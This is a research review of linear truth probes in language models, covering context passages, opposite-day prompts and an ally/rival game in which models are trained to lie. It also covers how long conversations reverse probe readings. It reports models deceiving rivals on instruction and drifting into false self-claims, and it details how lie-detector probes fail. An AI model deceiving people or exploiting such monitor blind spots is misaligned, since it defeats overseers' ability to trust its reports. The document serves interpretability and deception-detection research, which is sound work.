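The four models are SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, all trained to follow instructions. Three of the eight sets pair claims about disputed territories, politics or science with fact-checking text. Two more concern whether a bill matters to a company, and use either the bill or a description of the company as the passage.

The film claims come from *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025). People watched 53 old films and wrote 868 pairs of claims, one true in the film and one false, with as few words changed as possible. The passage is a synopsis of the film. The labels record truth in a story, so the pairs are suitable for testing truth in fiction.

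The last two sets use passages from Xie and colleagues on 1,244 yes-or-no questions. Adarsh and colleagues turned the questions into statements. Each statement has two passages, one meant to agree with what a model has stored and the other meant to contradict it.

Averaged over the statements in a set, θ went through three phases:

1. In the early layers, the vectors with and without the passage were nearly at right angles.
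2. The angle then fell sharply. In Llama and Mistral the fall began around layer 9 and reached its lowest point near layer 15. In Qwen and SmolLM it began around layers 14 to 16 and ended between layers 20 and 25.
3. In the later layers, θ stayed flat for most sets. It rose again in Llama, Mistral and Qwen for the contradicting passages and the political claims.

The angle never reached zero. The right angles at the start probably do not mean that the model represents truth in two separate ways. All four prompts end in the same words, so the vectors at the last position can differ only after attention has brought in the chosen answer. Until then they may be mostly noise, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, are typically within about a degree of perpendicular.

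*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) gives another reason to distrust early layers. In the same Llama model, probes trained on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, so they had learned something about the sentences' form rather than their truth.

Adarsh and colleagues suggest that the late rise reflects continued processing of a conflict, and they point to the competing heads that other researchers found in late layers.

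### Contradicting and agreeing passages

Any added text might turn the vector, so the experiment needs a comparison with irrelevant text. Adarsh and colleagues used random characters, random words, grammatical but meaningless text, Wikipedia paragraphs and passages that belonged to other statements. The table shows how many degrees larger θ was in the final layer with the real passage than with random characters matched to it in word count.

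| Statements and passages | Llama 8B | Mistral 12B | Qwen 4B | SmolLM 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting passages | 22.4 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| Agreeing passages | 2.0 | 0.5 | −4.1 | −3.1 |
| Political claims | 11.8 | 18.1 | 1.0 | −4.8 |
| Disputed territories | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 | −4.6 |
| Science claims | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | −1.4 |
| Film claims with a synopsis | 1.1 | 7.6 | −2.5 | −8.5 |
| Lobbying, bill as passage | −1.7 | −6.1 | 0.3 | −1.6 |
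| Lobbying, company as passage | −10.4 | −5.0 | −0.3 | −6.6 |

In every model, the contradicting passages turned the vector further than the agreeing ones. The gap was about 20 degrees in Llama. It was wider when the comparison text was Wikipedia paragraphs, with the contradicting passages turning the vector 18.1 degrees more than the irrelevant text and the agreeing ones 7.0 degrees less. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the effect of contradiction remained significant relative to all five kinds of irrelevant text in Llama and Mistral, but only relative to the three kinds of nonsense in Qwen and only relative to Wikipedia paragraphs in SmolLM.

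The passages argue for or against GPT-4's answers, so a contradicting passage contradicts GPT-4 and not necessarily the model being tested. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4 got 22.7% of these questions wrong, so some of the contradicting passages argue for the truth. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 55 to 57% on the same questions in 2023, little better than guessing. A small model may have no stored answer to contradict, or may have stored the opposite of GPT-4's. Either would reduce the measured contrast, so the effect of contradicting a model's own stored answer could be larger than the table suggests.

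The comparison also leaves out many statements, because Adarsh and colleagues kept only those for which the model wrote the required answer in all four prompts. With a passage in the prompt, Llama wrote the required answer 51% of the time when the passage contradicted GPT-4 and 41% when it agreed. The other three models also did so less often with agreeing passages. One likely reason is that an agreeing passage and the model's memory both contradict one of the two answers the model has to write. The remaining statements are then those for which the model most easily writes whichever answer is required, and they differ between the agreeing and contradicting sets.

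### Larger and smaller models

For most sets, a relevant passage turned the vector further than random text did in Llama and Mistral, but not in Qwen and SmolLM. In SmolLM, random characters turned it further than the real passage in seven of the eight sets. In the smaller models, context changed the vector's length instead. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that a narrower residual stream, with 2,048 numbers per position in SmolLM against 5,120 in Mistral, leaves less room for separate directions, so the model scales an existing one.

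The vector's length does not really distinguish the two groups, though. Compared with random characters, real passages lengthened the vector in all eight sets for both SmolLM and Llama, often by more for Llama. The groups differ only in the angle, and that contrast rests on four models, two of each size, each from a different developer. Width may not explain the difference. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that activations in a model with 8,192 numbers per position varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so a model's nominal width is a poor guide to how many dimensions it uses.

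### The answer the prompt calls for

The truth vector is the difference between two prompts that instruct the model to write different answers, so it must contain the instructed answer as well as anything the model represents about truth. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the same position, just before the answer. The probes could detect whether the model was about to write "True" or "False". They were most accurate near layer 14, and in the experiment with passages, Llama's θ was lowest near layer 15.

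The labels don't affect either measure. If a statement is labelled true, its vector is the activation for "Yes" minus the activation for "No". If it is labelled false, the subtraction runs the other way. A wrong label therefore changes the sign of both **v**₀ and **v**₁, which leaves the angle between them (θ) and the ratio of their lengths (m) the same. Even labels assigned at random would give the same θ and m.

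The labels follow the dataset even where the passage contradicts it. If an experimenter relabelled only the vectors with passages, according to truth in context, each contradicting passage would reverse **v**₁ but not **v**₀. The angle θ between them would become 180° − θ, so an angle of 40° would become 140° without any change in the model.

For their film claims, Zaranis and colleagues favoured films with few online reviews, so that models would be less likely to have seen them in training. Without a synopsis, a model can hardly know which claim in a pair is true, so **v**₀ can contain little about truth. The three phases still appear in the film data, so the fall in θ in the middle layers probably comes mostly from the instructed answer, which is the same with and without the synopsis. The letters (A) and (B) also contribute. Random ordering would cancel their effect in an average of vectors,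 but Adarsh and colleagues compute the angle for each statement and then average the angles.

Their probes are better evidence that the position also carries truth. The probes pool the activations of all statements, so a true answer is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No", and the effect of the instructed answer cancels if the set is balanced. They separated true from false answers best in the middle layers. Adarsh and colleagues take this as support for their two measures, θ and m, but the effect does not cancel in those measures. Averaging the vectors over a balanced set before computing the angle would fix this without a new experiment. Pooling may not always suffice, though, because Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe cannot always distinguish truth from the instructed answer.

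### What a large angle implies

The direction can turn by a large angle without any change in what the model represents as true. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements about simple facts with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". The two directions were almost at right angles, though the question adds no information about any fact.

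Two probes can work on the same statements even when the angle between their directions is large. Ying and colleagues compared probes trained on different kinds of truth. The ordinary cosine between two directions explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, while a cosine that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%. For example, probes with directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, and the probes rank most statements alike. The same caution applies to the angle θ, because a difference of activations can serve as a probe's direction.

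Adarsh and colleagues propose using θ to check retrieved documents, treating an unusually high value in late layers as a sign that a document conflicts with what the model has stored. The results with contradicting passages make that reasonable to try in larger models. But θ would not show whether the document or the model's stored information is right, and it correlated only weakly with how far a passage changed the model's probabilities for "True" and "False".

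### Whether truth in context has its own direction

The difference between contradicting and agreeing passages still needs an explanation, since both call for the same two answers. Suppose that without a passage the vector for a true statement is (3, 1), where the first component is for the instructed answer and the second is for the answer the model represents as correct. If a contradicting passage reverses the second component, the vector becomes (3, −1) and θ is 37°. An agreeing passage might strengthen the second component to 2, which turns the vector by only 15° and gives an m of 1.3. In Llama, the final-layer m was 1.34 for agreeing passages and 1.20 for contradicting ones, which roughly fits this picture.

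Suppose the model represents truth in context and truth in the world separately, with a component of 1 for each. The vector is (3, 1, 1) without a passage and (3, −1, 1) after a contradicting one, so θ is 35°. We can't distinguish this model from the previous one by the angle, because we don't know the size of each component. A component that marks which answer the passage favours, without representing truth, would also give similar angles.

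Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that reading activations at a single position also limits the result. The statement comes before the passage in their prompts, so the activations at the statement cannot reflect the passage. If the passage came first, an experimenter could read the activations at the statement's last word, before any request for an answer.

The existing data would allow a more direct test. Statements with agreeing and contradicting passages fill all four cells of the two-by-two test if the experimenter sorts each passage by the answer it supports, not by its relation to GPT-4. Each recorded activation then gets two labels, one for whether the written answer is true in the world and one for whether it is true given the passage. If probes trained on each label can predict that label on new statements where the two disagree, the model holds both kinds of truth at that position.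 If probes can predict only the label from the passage, the passage has replaced the stored fact, at least just before the model answers.

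## Opposite day: telling truth apart from the answer the context calls for

The truth vectors that turned when researchers added a passage also contained the answer the prompt told the model to write. Most truth probes have the same problem, less visibly. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so the true answer to an ordinary question is also the one the prompt calls for. A probe trained on such questions could have learned to detect either the truth or the expected answer.

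In the children's game opposite day, players say the opposite of what is true, so the expected reply to "Is Paris in France?" is "no". The game changes only the expected answer. Truth in context and truth in the world stay the same, because the players aren't supposing that Paris is anywhere else.

### Three turns that reverse a truth reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tried this on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They used yes-or-no questions on basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, balanced so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activations at that word, so they had activations even for the answer the model would not choose. They fitted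 a logistic regression probe to 90% of the questions, with no earlier text in the prompt, and kept the rest for testing.

Next they put a short script before the test questions. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of each real answer. The model's scripted reply is that it won't do this because today is not opposite day, which under the rules of the game means it agrees. Two examples follow, in which the model answers that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

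Gemma mostly gave the false answers that opposite day called for. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on the general factual questions, and from 90.0% to 26.7% on questions about itself, such as whether it is a large language model.

To summarise the probe's readings, Lampinen and colleagues used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here q is a question, a⁺ its true answer and a⁻ its false one, and φ is the probe's score before it is mapped to the range from 0 to 1. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe scores the false answers higher overall. As with the truth vectors, a shift that both answers share cancels out. One question with a large reversal can outweigh several with small gaps in the right direction, so the margin does not show how many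 questions flipped.

Without the script, the margin was clearly positive. It shrank a great deal after the announcement and was negative by the end of the two examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. The results were similar but noisier in Qwen3 14B, which got only 75 to 86% of the factual questions right to begin with.

### Two explanations and a repair

The model may have come to represent falsehoods as true while it played the game. Or the probe may have been detecting the expected answer all along, in which case the model's representation of the facts need not have changed. Both explanations predict a negative margin, so the reversal doesn't distinguish between them. A third possibility is that, because both players know the rules, "no" works as a code for "yes", and the activations at "No" might reflect that the reply conveys something true.

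Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned what behaviour the model treats as correct. To fix this, they added an opposite-day version of every training question, still labelled by the facts. A probe that follows the expected answer gets the ordinary prompts right and the opposite-day prompts wrong, so training has to find a direction along which true answers score higher on both kinds of prompt.

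They found one, so the activations still distinguished true answers from false ones during the game. This counts against the idea that the model had lost track of the facts. It doesn't show that the model was using the distinction, because they took their readings after the answer was in place. The repair also works only for the kinds of variation the added prompts cover. In some long conversations, the repaired probe still reversed on questions about the topic under discussion.

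### Allies, rivals and perfect aliasing

Jayabahu works out why a probe can fail like this, using a game in which every label is known. The system prompt sets a flag, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1". The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | True value | Prescribed answer |
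|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe only on the ally rows, where the model complies by being truthful. The truth labels and the prescribed-answer labels are identical on these rows, so fitting a probe for the prescribed answer would produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The training data give no reason to call the result a truth probe rather than a prescribed-answer probe.

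On the rival rows, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs against the two must add up to one. A probe that scores 0.1 against the truth scores 0.9 against the prescribed answer. A score far below chance against the truth therefore cannot show, by itself, that a model has hidden or stopped representing the truth.

Ordinary validation usually misses this problem because researchers test a probe on held-out examples of the same kind, where the truth and the answer the context calls for still agree. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe fitted on that wording's ally trials and a probe fitted earlier under another wording both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first probe's AUROC was 0.080 and the second's was 0.986.

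*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) raised this worry before the opposite-day game, showing that methods like contrast-consistent search can find features other than knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes fitted on prompts without Bob usually still gave the correct answer when Bob appeared, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. So when training labels match both the truth and the answer the context calls for, they don't determine which one a probe learns, and it may learn the truth.

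### Fitting on both kinds of trial

Jayabahu's remedy is similar to the one for opposite day. The probe is fitted on ally and rival trials together, labelled by the true value. The main test used Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning had rewarded it for deceiving rivals, and the trained model answered falsely on every rival trial. Each prompt also used a new pair of letters to stand for 0 and 1, so that the output would not reveal the answer.

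At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on held-out rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 in all three. It could not have reached that score with a weighted sum of a signal for "this is a rival" and one for the prescribed answer, because the true value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals.

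The probe's performance also depends on the layer. In one run, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly through the first half of the network, but its score then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27 of 42. This is consistent with the results from the quirky models, where the middle layers were the most reliable. Some deceiving models do not produce an inverted probe. A Llama and a Mistral model learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the flag, which made them wrong about half the time, and their ally-fitted probes still scored 0.815 and 0.969.

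Mixed fitting used about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers. The result therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the truth, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels.

The task is also very artificial. Each answer is a single letter, and the truth is one digit printed in the prompt. The digit is true only in context, since there is no access flag outside the game, and the probe may be reading a copy of it that attention carried forward. To check this, Jayabahu had models work the digit out from a rule, such as one that compares the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model told to deceive, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. But this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and three attempts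 to train a reliable deceiver on the harder task failed.

Recovering the digit is also weak evidence about its role in the model's answers. Adding the mixed-fit direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful. And the method needs labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model not yet caught deceiving.

### The same repair on other tests

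von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested a similar repair on larger models and more natural answers. They started from a probe trained on simple true and false statements, then added "forced-opposite" questions. In one, the system prompt says always to answer "No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both possible answers go into the training set, labelled by the facts.

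In one test, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction. The model is told to put a number in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4. The probe trained without forced-opposite questions had an AUROC of 0.105, and adding those questions to its training data raised it to 1.000. Square brackets have nothing to do with truth, so the earlier probes seem to have learned something closer to whether an answer follows instructions.

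The repair also helped on a test they had not built around it. They gave the model a persona, such as a flat-earther, and inserted a true and a false answer after the same prompt. The added questions raised the probe's AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B, from 0.668 to 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B and from 0.215 to 0.988 on Gemma 4 31B. In each model the hardest persona came from fiction. On Gemma 3, the repaired probe reached only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

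A context can call for a particular answer without explicitly ordering it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a deception probe that flagged a truthful answer as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. The probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

The way statements are labelled can again confuse truth with the expected answer. Ying and colleagues put true and false statements after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and counted a true statement as a lie because the user expected a false one. A high score on this set therefore means that the probe tracks the user's expectation. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, while a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. Long and colleagues trained probes to predict the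 model's output. These probes worked under honest, neutral and dishonest instructions, which the researchers took as a sign that the factual signal survives, but they could have succeeded using only information about that output.

Even when an experiment controls for the expected answer, a probe might track the model's own opinion instead of the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions and then say whether they believed their answers. One model gave 197 for 14 × 14 and endorsed it. Lu tested probes fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers in mathematics on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. This would be a fault in a fact-checker but might be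 desirable in a lie detector, because a model that believes 197 is mistaken, not lying.

### A checklist for probe design

Opposite day separates truth in the world from the expected answer, and the flag game separates truth in context from the expected answer. Neither separates truth in the world from truth in context. A probe's training and test sets should therefore include cases where all three agree and cases where each one differs from the other two.

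| What differs | Prompt | Answer | True in the world? | True in context? | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Suppose Paris were in Italy. Is Bordeaux in France or Italy? | France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth in the world | Suppose Paris were in Italy. Is the Eiffel Tower in France or Italy? | Italy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Truth in context | Suppose Paris were in Italy. In reality, is the Eiffel Tower in France or Italy? | France | Yes | No | Yes |
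| The expected answer | Suppose Paris were in Italy. Answer wrongly on purpose: is Bordeaux in France or Italy? | France | Yes | Yes | No |

The experimenter also needs to run each prompt with the other answer and compare the two readings. Mirror-image prompts, such as "Suppose Rome were in France", prevent either country's name from correlating with truth.

These cases are enough to find out what a reading consists of, if it is roughly a mixture. Add to c (truth in context) and w (truth in the world) a third part, e, which is +1 for the expected answer and −1 for the other. Half the gap between the score of the answer shown and the score of the other one is then

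h = a·c + b·w + d·e

Suppose a probe gives h = 1.0, 0.4, 0.8 and −0.2 on the four rows. Changing the sign of w lowers h from 1.0 to 0.4, so b is half the difference, or 0.3. In the same way, a is 0.1 and d is 0.6. This probe mostly follows the expected answer. It ranks every item in the first three rows as the expected answer would, and a test of ordinary questions would not reveal the problem. In a real model the weights may change with the context, so the experimenter should score each row separately and not rely on an average.

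Other properties can also be mistaken for truth. The format, Nora and scored-rounds items below come from von Klinski and colleagues, the multiplication item from Lu, and the letters item from Jayabahu.

| What might pass for truth | Example item | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying a format | Use square brackets. What is 7 + 6? | (13) | [11] |
| Being the likelier reply | After many rounds that mostly reward wrong answers: is 11 a prime number? | Yes | No |
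| A character's belief | You play Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 and may or may not say so. What is 7 × 6? | 42 | 13 |
| The model's own judgement | What is 14 × 14? (for a model that endorses 197) | 196 | 197 |
| The output symbol | The flag is 1. Reply L for 0 or K for 1, with new letters each time. | K | L |

Jayabahu recommends reporting one fixed probe beside any refitted ones when comparing prompts or models. Across 14 wordings, a single fixed probe had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000, while refitting on each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted results alone make it look as if the wording had changed what the model represents.

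A probe can pass many of these checks and still fail on a new one. Von Klinski and colleagues tried a probe that reads the activations after the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?". On Gemma 4 31B it scored at least 0.990 on the format, likelihood and Nora tests, but only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt. This is a good reason to keep at least one whole kind of context out of training and use it only for the final test.

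## A conversation that reverses the truth reading and a story that barely moves it

Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to a probe's training data, and the resulting probe ranked true answers above false ones even while the game required false ones. They then applied the probe after longer texts that never tell the model to answer wrongly. In some of these texts a chatbot comes to make strange claims about itself, and in others it writes a science-fiction story.

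### Replaying somebody else's conversation

The first conversation is a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the second, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras, which are energy centres of the body in Indian religious traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues changed the chatbot's name to "Gemma" and gave each transcript to Gemma 3 27B as if it were the model's own chat history.

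At successive points in the conversation, they took readings for true and false answers, as in the opposite-day test. Some questions were the general ones from that test, and others were about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

For the general questions, the margin between true and false answers stayed roughly the same throughout. For the questions on the topic, the margin was negative by the end of both conversations, so the probe scored the false answers higher than the true ones. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

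| Questions about | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| What the model is | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

Half the questions in each set have "yes" as the correct answer, so a model that said "yes" to everything would score 50%. Scores of 36.4% and 0% therefore mean that many answers reversed. The conversations also had a much more selective effect than opposite day, which had reversed most of the general science answers too. The drop to 63.3% on questions about what the model is fits the chakras conversation, since a chatbot that has just called itself a god is less likely to agree that it is a large language model.

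The question sets seem small. The consciousness scores match 19 and then 8 correct answers out of 22, and the chakras scores match 14 and then 0 out of 18. One or two unusual questions could therefore shift a percentage noticeably, but they could not explain the fall in the chakras score from 77.8% to zero.

The general questions look stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the probe's layer by how well the probe classified general questions in several settings, including these same conversations. But when they repeated the analysis layer by layer, the probe could classify truth reliably from around layers 24 to 26, and at every later layer it did better on the general questions than on the topic questions. The original probe, without the opposite-day repair, gave similar results.

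### Changing sides within one conversation

A model might react differently to a transcript than to a conversation it takes part in. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the published ones as Gemma's replies allowed. The reading for the topic questions reversed again.

They then used a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the reading swung depending on which side the model had just spoken for. By then the prompt contained both sides' arguments, so a reading that reflected everything asserted in it should have settled somewhere in between. The swings suggest that the reading follows the current speaker, but they would also appear if it followed the latest claim, whoever made it. A test in which the user presents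 both sides while the model takes notes would distinguish these explanations.

Another test added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user tells the model that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its responses, and the scripted reply criticises the earlier claims, with examples. This moved the reading for the chakras questions a long way back towards the correct answers, but it did not become positive. The earlier claims therefore still affected the reading after the model's reply had criticised them, whereas a competent reader drops a premise when the frame ends. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions also shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that playing a critic of its own replies might make a model less confident in what it says next.

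### Smaller models, another method and steering

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. The effect may grow with model size, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long text. The comparison covers only three sizes of Gemma 3. Qwen3 14B could not show a reversal because, even with no earlier text, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

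Contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels, was less robust. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. After the conversations, the directions from these runs were usually at or below chance on the topic questions, and often below chance on general questions too. A direction that separates true from false on short prompts can therefore fail in a long conversation, even on basic science.

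Because all these readings come from the answer itself, Lampinen and colleagues also ran a steering test at the position just before it. They used general questions to fit a direction that predicts whether "yes" is the right answer, then added it to the activations. With no earlier text, this made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to everything. After the chakras conversation, the same change made it more likely to say "no". After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as with no earlier text.

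A steering vector tested only on short prompts could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect later in a conversation, and success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another. But the steering test uses a different direction at a different position from the truth probe, so it doesn't show whether the reversed truth readings affect the answers.

### What counts as true about a model's own experience

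The probe "reverses" on the consciousness questions only if their labels are right, which is unclear. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, start from the position that whether language models are sentient has no empirical answer. What models say about it doesn't settle the matter either. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) quotes Google's chatbot LaMDA describing its awareness of its own existence, but points out that people could easily get language models to report the reverse. The consciousness experiment therefore shows that the reading changed sides along with the conversation, but not that the model came to represent a falsehood as true. The chakras conversation is better evidence of that because its questions are less open to dispute.

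Kaiser and Enderby trained their truth probes with a similar repair, including some prompts that told the model always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No". They asked models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families about their own sentience, with no conversation beforehand. The models mostly denied being sentient, and logistic regression probes classified the denials as true.

They then put a short prompt before the questions that directs the model's attention to its own processing. In Qwen3-32B, this raised the average probability of "Yes" to claims of sentience from 0.05 to 0.31, mostly because of a few questions, while the truth probe's average fell from 0.11 to 0.05. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of "Yes" rose from 0.22 to 0.45 while the probe stayed at about 0.2. One short prompt is a much weaker influence than a long conversation, and these readings come from the end of the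 question instead of the answer. Kaiser and Enderby suggest repeating the test after a conversation of several turns.

### Playing a part

Lampinen and colleagues explain the reversals as role-play, in which the model's activations adjust to its part in the conversation without the model forming a new belief. The argument between two models fits this explanation best, since it would be odd to say that a model's beliefs change with every message. The replayed transcripts fit it too, because a model can take on a part from a transcript it did not write.

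Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded average activations while three models played up to 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle, and while the models answered as the ordinary assistant. The assistant average minus the role average gives a direction that measures how close a model is to its usual manner. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved far towards the other end when the user discussed AI self-awareness or disclosed emotional problems.

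The user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, which would make the rapid swings in the two-sided argument unsurprising. They did not measure truth readings, so the link between moving away from the assistant's manner and reversing a truth reading is still a guess.

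Role-play alone does not always reverse a reading, though. On the same Gemma 3 27B, the repaired probe of von Klinski and colleagues still mostly separated true statements from false ones while the model played flat-earthers and others who deny the facts. Its AUROC was 0.945 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, a little higher than in the persona test with one shared prompt. Each conversation had only one question, about a settled fact, and one answer, and they leave open whether the probe would still work with a persona that develops over many turns. The two probes also differ in their training data, so testing both on the same transcripts would show whether the long conversation or the choice of probe causes the reversal.

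A third possibility is that the probe detects something that usually correlates with truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a study of models playing historical figures, warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. After a long conversation about a chatbot's inner life, it is more coherent for the chatbot to say it has qualia than to deny it.

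### Context that builds up

Models' stated opinions also change as text accumulates. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9%. Reading texts by or about political figures also led Grok 4 to change 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 to change 13.5%. When the models did their own web research, the changes were smaller, at most 10.8%.

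Geng and colleagues found that models' actions also changed, as measured by the tools they chose for a task. When one model tried to persuade another, the stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while the actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. In a smaller test, they blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. After reading conservative texts edited this way, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time, as it had with the full texts. They conclude that the general slant of the reading matters more than any particular information in it.

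These experiments measure only models' answers and actions, so they cannot show whether a truth reading would change with the answers. They make it likely that long contexts influence many kinds of answer, but their questions are about values and policy, where a model that changes its answer after being given an argument may be responding sensibly. They also stop at the end of one session. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for opinion drift, follows users and models through 10 to 50 sessions with simulated gaps of at least a day.

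*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows why a fixed probe might have trouble with long texts. Activations vary along more dimensions later in a text, and the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in the current activation. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into separate features, assume that each position is independent of the others. A truth probe trained on single questions relies on a similar assumption, that its direction means the same thing on the first page of a conversation as on the tenth.

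Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into a part that earlier text predicts and a part that is new. In 50 short stories written with clear breaks between events, the predictable parts were more alike within an event than across events. So Gemma 2 2B, the small model they used, carries slowly changing information about where it is in a story. The predictable part could plausibly also carry the role that a conversation gives the model, or the fact that a text is fiction, but they did not look for either.

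### Two stories

Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on two stories, both written by Google's Gemini 2.5 and edited by hand. In each prompt, the user asks for a story and the model's scripted reply is the story. One story describes an advanced society living inside the sun, unknown to anyone on Earth. In the other, a language model with the same name as the model under test becomes conscious. The user then asks questions as before.

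The reading hardly changed after the story about the sun. It changed somewhat more after the story about the conscious model, but much less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a model adapts more to a role it seems to have played than to an explicit pretence.

The claims appear in the model's own turns in both the conversations and the stories, so the two don't differ in who "wrote" them. They differ in that the chatbot speaks for itself in the conversations and writes as an author at the user's request in the stories. The second story is the better comparison because it shares its subject with the consciousness conversation. The sun story is harder to compare because Gemma's knowledge that nobody lives inside the sun is much firmer than anything it knew about chakras, where it was wrong on more than a fifth of the questions before the conversation started.

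Two stories are a small sample, and they differ from the conversations in ways besides being fiction. Each is a single exchange, and no user presses the model to defend what it has written. A closer comparison would present the chakras conversation word for word as a scene in a novel, then ask the same questions. If the reading no longer reversed, the fictional framing would be responsible.

The stories also help determine what the repaired probe measures. We can again model the reading of a true answer as the mixture a·c + b·w + d·e, where c, truth in context, now means truth according to the story or conversation.

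| Situation | c | w | e | Reading of the true answer | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question with no earlier text | +1 | +1 | +1 | a + b + d | Positive |
| Opposite day | +1 | +1 | −1 | a + b − d | Positive, after the repair |
| On the topic, after a conversation | −1 | +1 | −1 | b − a − d | Negative |
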